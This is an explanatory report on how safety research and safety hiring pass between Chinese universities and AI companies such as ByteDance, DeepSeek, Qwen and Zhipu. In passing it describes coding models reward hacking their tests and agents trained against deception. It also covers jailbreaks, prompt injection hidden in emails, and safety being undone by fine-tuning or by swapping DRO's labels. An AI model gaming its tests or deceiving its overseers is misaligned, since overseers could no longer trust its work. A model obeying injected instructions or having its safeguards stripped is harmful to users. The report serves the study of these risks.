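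In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at several stages. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, so the consistency of the effect is more convincing than its size.

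In the second, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models (among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models pre-trained on more data.

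These models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and Ji and colleagues say they didn't check the effect throughout training. The main experiments also fine-tuned models on example texts, so they are weaker evidence about safety training that uses reinforcement learning. If the pattern holds for larger models, it matters a lot for DeepSeek and Qwen, because anyone can fine-tune the weights they publish.

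Before releasing a model, a company could act on this finding by testing whether the model's safeguards survive further fine-tuning. The finding might also help a capabilities team preserve useful skills during later training. But a reasoning team can't add it directly to its training as it can GRPO, so a safety researcher who joins such a team may never use it.

### Safety prompts: a case in between

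Zheng's work on safety prompts, done before he joined Qwen, combines a general technique with knowledge specific to safety. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) first asked why telling a model to avoid harmful answers works. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate matching pairs of harmful and harmless questions, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recycling. After filtering and checking, they kept 100 questions of each kind. They then examined how eight open chatbots represented the questions internally just before answering.

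The chatbots could distinguish most harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and adding one barely improved this. The prompt moved the internal representations of both kinds of question in a direction that made refusal more likely, which explains why safety prompts can also make a chatbot refuse harmless ones.

Zheng and colleagues used this finding to build Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which replaces the words of the safety prompt with adjustable numbers and leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Training adjusts those numbers to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. A penalty limits other changes to the representation. Without it, the chatbots' answers to ordinary requests became noticeably worse.

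| Average over eight chatbots | Ordinary safety prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct test) | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench test) | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Complied with harmful requests under a jailbreak attack | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Refused harmless requests | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Win rate on ordinary requests | 62.5% | 63.5% |

DRO reduced both kinds of mistake, which is better than just making a chatbot refuse more. The jailbreak result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers reused attacks designed against one of the chatbots instead of tailoring them to the new prompts. Attacks designed against those prompts might succeed more often.

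The general technique is to find a direction inside a model that corresponds to some behaviour and train an input to move along it. The same approach might work for making answers more concise or reasoning more careful, though DRO's results don't show that. The matched questions and the distinction between justified and unjustified refusals are specific to safety, but they would also help a product team that wanted fewer needless refusals.

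Zheng and colleagues point out that someone could also use the method to make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, by swapping the "harmful" and "harmless" labels.

### Is skill in post-training itself safety expertise?

If alignment means making a model behave as intended, anyone who can do this reliably has some safety expertise, even if their job is to improve reasoning. This argument is strongest when the training teaches a model to follow instructions. For example, training an agent not to delete files that a user has told it only to read makes it both more useful and safer, and the work is much the same whichever aim the company has.

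Training a model to follow instructions isn't enough to make it safe, because users can ask for harmful things, such as help with a cyberattack. Developers also have to decide which instructions the model should refuse, and skill in optimisation doesn't help them decide.

The argument also applies to reward hacking. A coding model may learn to pass its tests by recognising them instead of solving the problem. Companies have commercial reasons to stop this, since customers want programs that work. Finding the fault takes the same suspicion of high scores as frontier safety research, where a capable system that exploits gaps in its instructions could do far more damage. A former safety specialist who does this on a reasoning team still uses part of their expertise, even if all their papers are about mathematics.

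But a company has a commercial reason to fix only the reward hacking that it notices and that affects its product. The argument fails when nobody measures the harm. In the example above, leaving harm out of the calculation gives the harmful answer an advantage of +1. A more skilled engineer, or a more stable algorithm such as GSPO, would then train the model more efficiently to give that answer.

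Answers that score well on helpfulness aren't necessarily safe. *BeaverTails* (2023), the paper on the Peking University group's dataset of safety ratings, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether an answer was safe. The single-preference experiment also supports this, since harmlessness improved much less when raters gave one overall judgement than when they judged harm separately.

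The safety-prompt experiments are evidence against relying on more capable models to avoid harm just because they recognise it better. The eight chatbots could largely distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, but without a safety prompt they still complied with an average of 47 percent of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. Two of the eight, which had extensive safety training, complied with 1 and 3 percent. These were small models from 2023, and current ones may refuse far more often. If they do, it is probably because someone decided that they should, and trained and tested them for it.

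## What safety jobs do the companies offer?

Of the four employers, ByteDance describes its safety jobs most clearly in public. In October 2026 its Seed team started recruiting ten researchers for frontier safety, and the company also employs analysts and reviewers to handle harmful or illegal content. The evidence on DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu comes mostly from their safety tools, tests and release decisions, which show that somebody does safety work for each company but rarely show who.

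### Four kinds of work at ByteDance

In 2025 ByteDance advertised for a *Senior Model Safety Analyst* in Singapore to design safety evaluations, analyse the results and advise the people who build its models and products. It warned applicants that they might see hate speech, self-harm, violence and material about child safety. They needed a bachelor's degree, which could be in international relations or public policy, and high proficiency in English and Mandarin. ByteDance preferred people with at least five years in AI safety, risk management, or trust and safety (enforcing rules on what users can post and see). A doctoral student who had built safety tests could do this job, but a policy graduate with experience in content moderation is the more obvious candidate.

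ByteDance doesn't always treat red teaming as research either. Another ByteDance notice from 2025, *Model Red-teaming Analyst*, which Outscal copied, required only a "foundational understanding" of large models, along with analytical and project management skills. An interest in alignment research was a bonus.

ByteDance's notice for its new department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, describes a much more technical job. The researchers will use reinforcement learning to train agents to stay under control while using tools, running code and working through long tasks. They will design training environments and rewards to reduce deception, reward hacking and unauthorised actions. They will also teach agents to check their permissions and stop when necessary, test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build systems that monitor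 an agent's actions, written reasoning and internal representations.

Some duties in the same notice are closer to computer security. ByteDance wants researchers to build automated attacks and use them to protect models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. The job also requires machine learning, because the weakness is in how the model behaves. Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua does very similar research and has used teams of chat agents to break other systems' safeguards.

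General post-training jobs can have almost the same title as safety jobs. In 2024, ByteDance said an "Alignment team" worked on instruction fine-tuning, reward models, RLHF and related methods, including reinforcement learning from the judgements of other AI models. The description did not mention reducing harm. Jobs like these probably now belong to the departments that Seed created in a 2026 restructuring. TechNode reports that one is called Horizon RL, and that two others handle post-training for business products and consumer chatbots.

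| Kind of work | Where ByteDance advertised or described it | A few words from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Senior Model Safety Analyst, 2025 | "surface safety issues" |
| Security | Alignment & Preparedness, 2026 | "prompt injection" |
| Frontier safety | Alignment & Preparedness, 2026 | "evaluate dangerous capabilities" |
| General post-training | Alignment team, 2024 | "instruction tuning, reward models, RLHF" |

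### Who could get a job in the new department?

ByteDance doesn't require experience in safety research for its Alignment & Preparedness posts, though it prefers applicants who have researched how to oversee, monitor or interpret models. Applicants need a strong grounding in machine learning, the ability to run experiments independently, and practical experience in at least one area such as agent training, datasets, evaluation or computing infrastructure. The notice doesn't specify a degree or years of experience. ByteDance does require "a genuine commitment to advancing safety alongside capabilities", but this is hard to check in an interview.

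ByteDance could therefore fill all ten posts with reinforcement learning engineers who have never published a safety paper. It may have good reason to hire some, since large-scale agent training is difficult and few safety researchers have done it. The Responsible AI team, one of eight listed on ByteDance Seed's website before the new department absorbed it, also valued engineering ability. The team's notice for a research scientist, copied in ScoutJobs' *Research Scientist*, mentions success in international programming contests.

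Graduates of the university alignment groups would still be strong candidates. ByteDance wants safety training that survives further training, the problem Ji and colleagues studied in Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua has published on the safety of models that use tools. Location would also help, since each of the four main groups is in Beijing or Shanghai. According to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, the posts are in those two cities and San Jose, California.

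ByteDance advertises a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000 a year for the American post, before bonuses and stock. This range shows that the company is seeking researchers rather than reviewers, but it is a poor guide to pay in Beijing.

The new team may also have better resources than a university laboratory. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build frontier models. Seed hasn't given a figure, and "comparable" could refer to each researcher's share or to the whole team's. If it refers to each researcher's share, a team of ten would still have a small part of the total.

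It is less clear how much influence the researchers will have over releases. According to the job notice, they will provide evidence to guide decisions about developing and deploying models. The notice doesn't mention a power to delay a release. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Wu can stop a release but is also responsible for making Seed's models competitive. The department plans to use independent testing and work with universities, which could provide a useful outside check if the testers are free to publish their findings.

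ByteDance Seed's recruitment page invites applicants to advance "model capabilities and safety in tandem", so a researcher who takes one of these jobs may spend some time on capabilities work. ByteDance also wants the safety training to leave agents with their "useful autonomy". The jobs are too new for published work to show how they balance capabilities and safety in practice.

### The data and safety department

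The other ByteDance department with "safety" in its name seems mainly to supply data. TechNode reported in August 2026 that this AI data and safety department ranks alongside Seed, Flow (the product division) and Douyin (the video business). It grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023 to support Seed, TikTok and Dola, the overseas version of its Doubao chatbot.

TechNode lists the duties as finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and evaluating quality. A company needs all of these to build a capable model, and none has the stated aim of reducing harm.

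Translation adds to the confusion about the unit's purpose. Cheng calls it a "data and security" unit in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, the English edition of a 36Kr report, and presents it as an expansion of ByteDance's in-house data operations. The Chinese name can mean either "security" or "safety", so it could refer to protecting datasets from theft or misuse, keeping illegal material out of them, or the safety of the models trained on them.

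The department's head, Wang Yinglei, also known as Adam Wang, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, a background closer to content safety than to research on deception or loss of control. The Senior Model Safety Analyst post was in a "Seed Global Data Team", which was probably part of the team that became the new department, though this isn't confirmed. If it was, some of ByteDance's content safety analysts now work in the department.

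The department probably doesn't recruit many people from university alignment groups. TechNode doesn't mention university recruitment, and the analyst notice didn't require a machine learning degree. Work on rating and preference data would suit alignment graduates best, since some students have managed raters, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF. But a graduate who moved from harm ratings to ratings of programming answers would be doing capabilities work in a "safety" department.

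### What DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu have published

There isn't enough evidence to say how many safety jobs the other three companies advertise. In the Epoch AI study of 1,604 Chinese job postings, Wu and colleagues sorted technical roles into eight areas, including coding, role-play, robotics and voice, but not safety. They chose these categories to learn about the companies' strategies and products, so safety jobs could still be among the postings for post-training or compliance. DeepSeek had only 47 postings of any kind, so even one or two safety jobs would have been a noticeable share.

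All three companies have made or published something that requires safety staff, or at least outside help. Qwen's best-known safety product is Qwen3Guard, a family of models that classify users' requests and chatbots' answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Building it requires people to define the categories, collect and label examples, train the classifiers and check how often they are wrong. This is mainly content safety work, which suits people who have built safety datasets at a university. It isn't clear whether any of Qwen3Guard's authors came from the four university groups.

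DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 reasoning model with the September 2025 *Nature* version of the R1 paper. The paper's author list covers work on the whole model, so it doesn't show who ran the safety tests. Zhihong Shao, from Huang's group, contributed to R1, but his record is in mathematical reasoning, so his name on the paper isn't evidence that the evaluation used the group's safety methods.

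Less than three months later, DeepSeek released V3.2 with an accompanying document that didn't mention safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called it "extremely irresponsible" if the company had skipped the tests. The article mainly argued that companies have to find dangerous capabilities before releasing open-weight models, because safeguards on these models are easy to remove and a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. It also said that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them.

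The R1 paper makes the second possibility more plausible because it shows that DeepSeek had people who could evaluate a model's safety. The SemiAnalysis review also found that Chinese developers normally published no results. But neither point refutes the criticism that outsiders could not tell whether anyone had checked V3.2 for severe risks.

DeepSeek had promised more than this. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments, which Singer (2025) describes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. They promised to use red teaming to identify severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to build organisational structures for the safety of frontier systems. A company that kept the last promise would need to make somebody responsible for safety, though that person could be a compliance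 manager with other duties.

DeepSeek has since said that it does run safety tests. It has also worked on reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI covered in its October 2026 newsletter. The reward hacking work is relevant to frontier safety, but it is at most a partial answer to Transformer, because it doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Zhipu took a precaution closer to the kind Transformer wanted. In August 2026 it warned that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu published the model's scores on two hacking tests and spent the two weeks evaluating its safety with vetted security partners. OpenAI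 and Anthropic permanently restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, but Zhipu largely lost control over who used GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

Somebody at Zhipu had to run or commission the hacking tests, judge that the results justified a delay, and work with the partners. These are frontier safety duties, and the delay shows that such work can affect a release date at a Chinese company. But Zhipu doesn't necessarily have a large safety team. It buys some of its testing from NetEase, and a company that does this may need only a few people who can choose the tests and understand the results. Some of the best safety jobs connected with these models could therefore be at the testing firms.

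### How the law affects demand for safety staff

Chinese law makes platform operators responsible for censoring illegal content, as Today Headline's *ByteDance's China head of content quality leaves amid stricter censorship requirements* explains. This makes content safety staff hard to do without. ByteDance has had a content quality team since 2017, and it covers more than ten products. According to past job descriptions, the work needed people because "some highly sensitive content cannot be spotted by machine".

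Language models have added to this work, because companies have to prepare regulatory filings for them and keep up with new rules. Staff who can do this are commercially valuable because they can help get a suspended product back online. Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline in mid-2026 while it worked out how to comply with regulations on AI services that imitate people, and ByteDance then did the same with Doubao's, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026).

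Reasoning models make content safety more technical. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 by the think tank CAICT and Ant Group. They found content in sensitive categories in 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes and called this a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this content. Controlling the reasoning without making it less accurate is a training problem, so a company might hire an alignment researcher to help it comply with a content rule.

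Companies face much less legal pressure to hire people who study deception or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new requirements. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

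The incentives have started to change. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in July, though DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that this doesn't clearly show concern about alignment as safety researchers use the term. By September, the internet regulator had also flagged loss of control as a risk.

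CAICT's benchmark gives companies a reason to employ someone who understands these tests, but it isn't legally required, and a bad result doesn't necessarily stop a release. In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu and rated 11 of them medium or high risk. A company that cares about its rating could hire frontier safety researchers, but training its next model to do better on the test would take fewer people and less expertise.

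Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, found in early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if companies hired mainly to prevent harmful answers. But loss of control may also be a harder problem, so the finding is only weak evidence about hiring.

### How many people work on safety?

ByteDance's target of ten researchers is the clearest figure, but it covers only new recruits. The department also includes the former Responsible AI team and people who moved from the Chat team, and Lianhe Zaobao doesn't report the size of either group. Ten is the initial target, and AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed describes the effort as a long-term investment, so the number could grow. Ten hires would be few compared with the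 dozens of specialists who reportedly left Seed in a single year.

The closest available figure for the number of safety researchers at DeepSeek is the small number of compliance staff named in its papers. That count could include lawyers and administrators, and it omits researchers who test models for safety as part of an engineering job. DeepSeek is a private company, so unlike Alibaba and Zhipu, it doesn't have to publish annual reports for shareholders. But even an annual report would help little if it gave only total staff or research staff, without counting safety researchers separately.

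The letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index don't show how many safety researchers a company employs. The highest grade in the edition that Transformer covered in late 2025 was Anthropic's C+. Even a reliable headcount would need to count content reviewers, security engineers and frontier safety researchers separately, because a company could employ hundreds of content reviewers and no frontier safety researchers.

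## What safety methods and data have passed from universities into companies?

A company can use a university's safety research without hiring the researchers. It can write a paper with them, bring them in to work on one model, or download their data. A shared author list shows that people worked together, but it doesn't prove that the company used what they produced. The evidence is stronger if the company says it used a particular method or dataset in a released model, and stronger still if someone measured how much safer that model became. Baichuan 2, a language model from 2023, comes closest to having all of this evidence, but the university's contribution is still hard to separate from the company's.

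### Baichuan 2

Baichuan, a Chinese start-up, released Baichuan 2 in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions for research and commercial use. In *Baichuan 2*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained it. The 55 authors appear in alphabetical order by given name, so the first is Aiyuan Yang, not Yaodong Yang. Seven are from Peking University: Yaodong Yang, Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang, Xuehai Pan, Mickel Liu, Juntao Dai and Ruiyang Sun. The paper doesn't specify which of the six besides Yaodong Yang were students, or what any of the seven did.

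They were well qualified to work on safety training, since all except Zhang also co-wrote Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, assuming that Juntao Dai is the Josef Dai named on those papers. The Berggruen profile credits the Peking University professor with leading alignment for Baichuan 2 and two other models, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI. An alphabetical author list doesn't show whether he led alignment.

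Baichuan's safety work started during pre-training. The company filtered violence, pornography and hate speech out of the training text. It also collected several million web pages from hundreds of reputable sites on subjects such as law, policy, vulnerable groups and "traditional virtues", and sampled them more often in training.

For the later stages, ten annotators with a background in internet security wrote the first safety prompts, which produced about 1,000 annotated examples. They then guided 50 outsourced workers, who produced 200,000 prompts to attack the partly trained model. The whole procedure covered six types of attack and more than 100 categories of safety values.

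Baichuan then trained the model on a small amount of data to fix particular weaknesses, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. After that, it used reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm and a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

Although seven people from Peking University took part, little of this is distinctive to the university's group. Baichuan describes a single reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. That model could have combined two separate scores, but the paper doesn't mention the cost model or the limit on harm that define Safe RLHF, the group's best-known method.

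Their data probably played little part in the reward model either. Baichuan trained it only on answers written by its own models, and found that adding answers from open datasets and other companies' models did not make it more accurate. If other companies have found the same, they have little use for the answers in a university dataset, but they could still reuse its prompts, harm categories and rater instructions.

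Baichuan cites BeaverTails as the inspiration for its own safety test, which covers seven categories of harm. Annotators wrote 1,400 samples, Baichuan used a model to expand these to 70,000, and people then cleaned up the results. The larger Baichuan 2 chat model averaged 97.5 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for the best competitor, Vicuna 13B.

The results look different with one category, "sensitive topics", taken out. The right-hand column is a simple average of the other six scores.

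| Chat model | Sensitive topics | Average of the other six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 13B | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 78.2% | 98.1% |
| ChatGLM 2 6B | 61.8% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 61.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.4% | 98.7% |

Nearly all of Baichuan's lead comes from sensitive topics, a part of content safety that matters a great deal to Chinese regulators. In a Chinese company's test, these topics probably include political questions, which the developers of Vicuna and Llama had little reason to train for. The five models are almost level on discrimination, illegal content, health and the other categories.

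This comparison can't show what the safety training changed, because the models differ in many other ways. Aiyuan Yang and colleagues also compared Baichuan 2 before and after safety alignment, and they report that harmlessness improved substantially while helpfulness hardly changed. This is useful evidence because safety training often makes a model less helpful, but the company made the measurement itself and presents the result in a chart without an overall figure.

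A third result comes from a test of toxic statements about minority groups, where lower scores are better. Baichuan 2 13B scored 11.48 and Llama 2 13B scored 13.24. Both models were tested before fine-tuning, so the difference isn't evidence about alignment training and could at most reflect Baichuan's choice of training text.

For Baichuan 2, there is therefore good evidence of shared work, a stated use of a university dataset as a pattern for a test, and a measured improvement in a released model. The evidence linking the university's contribution to that improvement is weaker, because the improvement came from the whole process, including the work of 60 annotators, and there is no version of the model trained without the Peking University researchers for comparison. A paper from 2023 also cannot show whether Baichuan kept using these methods in its later models.

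### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

A dataset can reach companies whose staff have never met its authors. In 2024, Yaodong Yang's group released 166,800 preference records, each comparing two answers to the same prompt (Ji, Hong and colleagues, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 2024). The "dual-preference" data has separate ratings for which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, while the "single-preference" data has one overall choice that must balance helpfulness against harm.

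The dataset also has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for safety. It uses 19 categories of harm, up from 14 in Safe RLHF, including cybercrime, endangering national security, human trafficking and animal abuse. Unsafe answers also get one of three severity levels. Minor harm is short-term, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs a professional or government response. Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and requires national or international resources.

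A company could use severity labels to block a request about making a weapon and only attach a warning to an insult. But like the 14 earlier categories, the labels would help little with loss of control.

Eight of the nine authors are from Peking University. The ninth, Boxun Li, is from Infinigence-AI, a start-up that provides computing infrastructure for AI and isn't one of the main employers of alignment graduates. Li isn't among the four people marked as core authors. One author's company affiliation on a paper like this is very weak evidence that the company gained any methods or data from the work.

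Some expertise also moved from companies to universities. The group employed 28 full-time annotators who had considerable experience labelling text for major commercial language models. They earned roughly $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage. Skills in judging harmful answers can therefore move between companies and universities through contract workers who are not listed as authors.

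The licence lets anyone use the data for non-commercial purposes, but a company would need separate permission to train a commercial model on it. The company could instead copy the general idea and collect its own ratings, as Baichuan did with BeaverTails for its safety test. A model report that does not mention the dataset is therefore weak evidence that the company learned nothing from the group's work.

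Ji and colleagues also used small models to generate the answers, so that academics could repeat the training on a single machine with eight processors. The models were Alpaca chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters, built on three generations of Meta's Llama. A company, however, would collect answers from its own, much larger models anyway. The group acknowledges that the dataset is small compared with those of commercial developers.

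A safety improvement has been measured only in these research models. After training on the dual-preference data, the new chatbots were preferred to the originals 86.5 to 94 percent of the time for harmlessness and about 87 to 88 percent of the time for helpfulness. With the single-preference data, the figures were 86 to 89 percent and 81 to 84 percent. Separate ratings for harmlessness and helpfulness seem to work better, but some of the gain could have come from the algorithm, because the group used Safe RLHF for the dual-preference data and ordinary RLHF for the single-preference data.

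The result that companies can most easily reuse may be a classifier trained on the labels, since they can run it on any model's answers. It judged whether an answer was safe with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for Meta's Llama Guard 2. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 5 percent of the unsafe answers. A gap that large suggests the test used a much broader definition of harm than OpenAI's tool did, which would favour a classifier trained on that definition. The classifier was worse at judging severity than safety, and recognised only 64 percent of the severe cases as severe.

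The group also used its scoring models to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of other developers' chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The ratings gave outsiders some information about Qwen1.5, but the group didn't need Alibaba's cooperation to produce them because the model's weights were public. The ratings are not evidence that Qwen's developers saw or acted on them.

### Joint papers and security tools

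Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua has an unusually direct route to a company, Zhipu. In 2023, Huang and Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, co-wrote *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* with others, on aligning language models without retraining them. Ji and colleagues list it among the methods that developers can use for safety. At least three of its authors, Jiale Cheng, Xiao Liu and Pei Ke, also worked on AlignBench, a test of how well models are aligned in Chinese. Zhipu reportedly bought Lingxin, Huang's chatbot company, in 2023.

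With so many connections, an idea from Huang's group could easily have reached Zhipu's engineers. But Tang is a Tsinghua professor as well as a founder, so his name on a paper doesn't make it a company project. Stronger evidence than a shared author list would be Zhipu naming one of the group's methods or tests in the documentation of a released model.

An internship links Fudan's work on RLHF to ByteDance. This shows that both are interested in more reliable reward models, but not that ByteDance used a solution from Fudan in Doubao.

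Joint work on agents has a more urgent practical purpose. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can install and connect to their files and accounts, spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned, through its vulnerability database, of security risks in some versions. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about malicious plugins, misread instructions and prompt injection that could make the agent leak data.

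Tsinghua and Ant Group responded with a security framework for OpenClaw. Concordia AI describes it as having five layers that cover the agent's lifecycle. Such a framework aims to protect an agent at every stage, since checking its final answer doesn't help if a plugin has already copied the user's passwords. China's main AI standards committee took a similar approach in a draft guide that covers installing, configuring, using and uninstalling OpenClaw. Lifecycle checks are common in computer security, so the committee may not have taken anything from the framework.

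The framework counts as joint work between a university and a company, but its use in a product is not confirmed. It deals more with security around an agent than with training the model inside it. "Tsinghua" could mean any of several departments, so the framework isn't necessarily a transfer from Huang's or Zhu's group.

In another response to OpenClaw, researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch, a code change that fixes it. Anyone with access to the code can check whether a later version includes the patch, and can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. A framework is much harder to trace because a company can adopt parts of it under other names without changing any particular line of code.

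In early 2026 CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. University datasets of harmful questions and answers are better suited to the problem of harmful content. To make agents refuse unsafe or malicious tasks more reliably, companies need tests in which an agent has tools and permissions and could do damage.

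### What Concordia AI's risk indices measure

If companies were gaining safety expertise and continuing to use it, their models might be expected to become safer. Concordia AI tests from outside the companies whether this is happening, using its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first results, which covered models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, up to the third quarter of 2025.

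Each model gets a capability score and a safety score for each risk. For cyberattacks, the capability tests check what a model knows about hacking and whether it can exploit a flaw and solve practical hacking challenges. The safety tests include measures of how often a model refuses harmful scientific questions and how well it withstands 31 kinds of jailbreak. For loss of control, Concordia uses an honesty test as an early warning, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

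Concordia's Risk Index combines a model's capability and safety scores, rating a model as riskier if it is more capable and less safe. The index can therefore rise even if a company's safeguards are as good as before. This seems to have happened with reasoning models, which scored far higher than other models on capability and about the same on safety. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the best score on one set of practical hacking challenges rose from 25 to 40.

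Concordia's headline figures for that year were increases of 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These are changes in the highest index that any model had reached so far. That record can never fall, and one reckless release could raise it while every other developer improved. DeepSeek's and Qwen's own indices for cyber, biological and chemical risks rose and then declined during the same period.

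In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but safety against loss of control had not. This is consistent with companies adopting the university work that is easiest to pass on, since datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF can help with refusals but do little for honesty. But companies could have produced the same result without any university research by putting more effort into misuse, which regulators and customers notice sooner.

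In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase was far larger than those of the previous year. Models did become much better at hacking in 2026, and Zhipu's decision in August to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 suggests that developers had noticed. But Concordia had launched the second version of its platform on 19 July, less than a month before the announcement. If the new version uses harder tests or a different formula, some of the rise could come from the change in measurement. Testing the old and new models on the same version would allow a fair comparison.

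These movements can't be credited to or blamed on particular hires. Well over a hundred researchers and engineers worked on DeepSeek's V3 alone, and an index for the finished model can't separate their contributions. Two graduates from the same group could also offset each other, one improving refusals and the other reasoning, and the index would show only the net result.

The timing is also weak evidence that hiring explains the pattern. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, all had an early rise and a later decline. Three companies with different staff are more likely to have responded to something they had in common, such as regulation or similar training methods, than to have each hired the right person at about the same time.

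A company could measure the value of a university method by training two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and having an independent tester score both. The cost would be modest if the method is used in a late stage of post-training. A researcher's value is much harder to measure, because someone who persuades colleagues to run an extra test or delay a release may affect a model's safety without contributing any method that could be removed for comparison.
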